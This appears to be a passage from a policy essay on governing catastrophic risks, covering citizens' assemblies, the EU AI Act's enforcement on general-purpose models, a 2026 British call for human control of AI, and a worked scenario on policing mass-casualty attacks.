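The size of the assembly matters too. Suppose 45 per cent of the public would support a ban after studying the question. A random assembly of 100 people would still have about a 13 per cent chance of producing a majority for the ban, but with Dahl's thousand members the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent. This assumes that people who accept an invitation think like those who refuse, which organisers can only partly ensure.

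The organisers also have a lot of influence, because they choose the experts and word the questions. The experiments on lives saved and lives lost suggest that they should present the figures both ways. The hardest problem is scale. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together about a hundred people, chosen by lottery from around the world, to discuss climate change online, but no government had to act on what they said.

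### What governments have set up for AI

The European Union has gone further than most governments in giving a public body power over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

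The Act delegates limited powers and divides functions among separate bodies, an arrangement unlike a guardian institution. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a model, the Commission decides what to do, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel a fine. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

The Act may cover too little, however. It exempts military uses, as Buterin expects most safety laws to do, and he thinks armed forces are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of at most €1.2 billion, which it might accept in exchange for a lead over its rivals. Losing access to the European market would probably deter it more.

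Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He hopes for a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that his plan, the "Manchester Compact", would cover independent safety checks, incident reports and people's ability to step in.

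Checks of this kind can find faults but cannot yet certify that a powerful system is safe. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence that they will work on more powerful systems. The states would also have to agree on who may inspect whom and what happens when a country refuses. Nuclear inspections have most often broken down over these questions.

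### A few hours to save a city

Suppose the 8,000 attackers in the hard case each make one attempt, and the attempts are spread evenly over fifty years. That is 160 attempts a year.

| Design | What it could do within hours | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Limited delegation | Send police at once under a plan approved earlier | Much of their privacy |
| Expiry | Nothing by itself | Protection, if renewal fails |
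| Separated functions | Act only if the decision can come afterwards | Some wrongful arrests and some national independence |
| Dispersed protection | Slow a virus, but not stop a bomb | Life in big cities, if they moved away for safety |
| Citizens' assembly | Nothing, but it could set the rules beforehand | The power to reconsider those rules during an attack |

Only police with standing authority could act in time. They would not need to be a guardian institution, because the public's right to dismiss their chief does not slow down arrests. If they stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts, the world would lose about one city every six years.

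To do even that well, the police would have to watch almost everyone, much as in Bostrom's Panopticon. They would also have to act before they were sure. If 99 out of 100 alarms were false, they would arrest nearly 16,000 innocent people a year worldwide. A guardian would face the same problem, but if the police were accountable, a court could free those people within days and investigate why the alarms were wrong. A citizens' assembly could decide beforehand how many false alarms to tolerate.

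A sunset clause would need careful wording. If the whole system lapsed for a month because a legislature failed to renew it, about 13 attempts would take place with nobody specially equipped to stop them. It would be safer for the chief's appointment and the broadest powers to expire while a basic service continued. But the basic service might become permanent, as Britain's temporary terrorism law did.

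Accountable institutions would struggle most with a government that refused to take part. A country of 80 million people would contain about 80 of the attackers, enough for more than one attempt a year. The Security Council could not wait thirteen years, as it did with North Korea. Other countries would have to seal that country's borders or force their way in, and either could start a war. An overwhelmingly powerful guardian might impose policing with less fighting, but the people it policed would have no way to remove it.

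Better defences would help if the weapon were a virus, but there would be little defence against a bomb except persuading people to leave large cities. That would reduce the deaths from each attack but greatly disrupt how people live and work.

In one respect, this case is easier for accountable institutions than a rarer danger. With 160 attempts a year, auditors could measure how many the police stopped, and voters would be unlikely to forget why they were paying for the police. But a virus that could kill everyone might appear only once a century, so voters might lose interest long before then, and there would be no failures to learn from. A legislature could guarantee the inspectors' budget for ten or twenty years at a time, but people would have to accept the risk that a later legislature would cut it just before the virus appeared.
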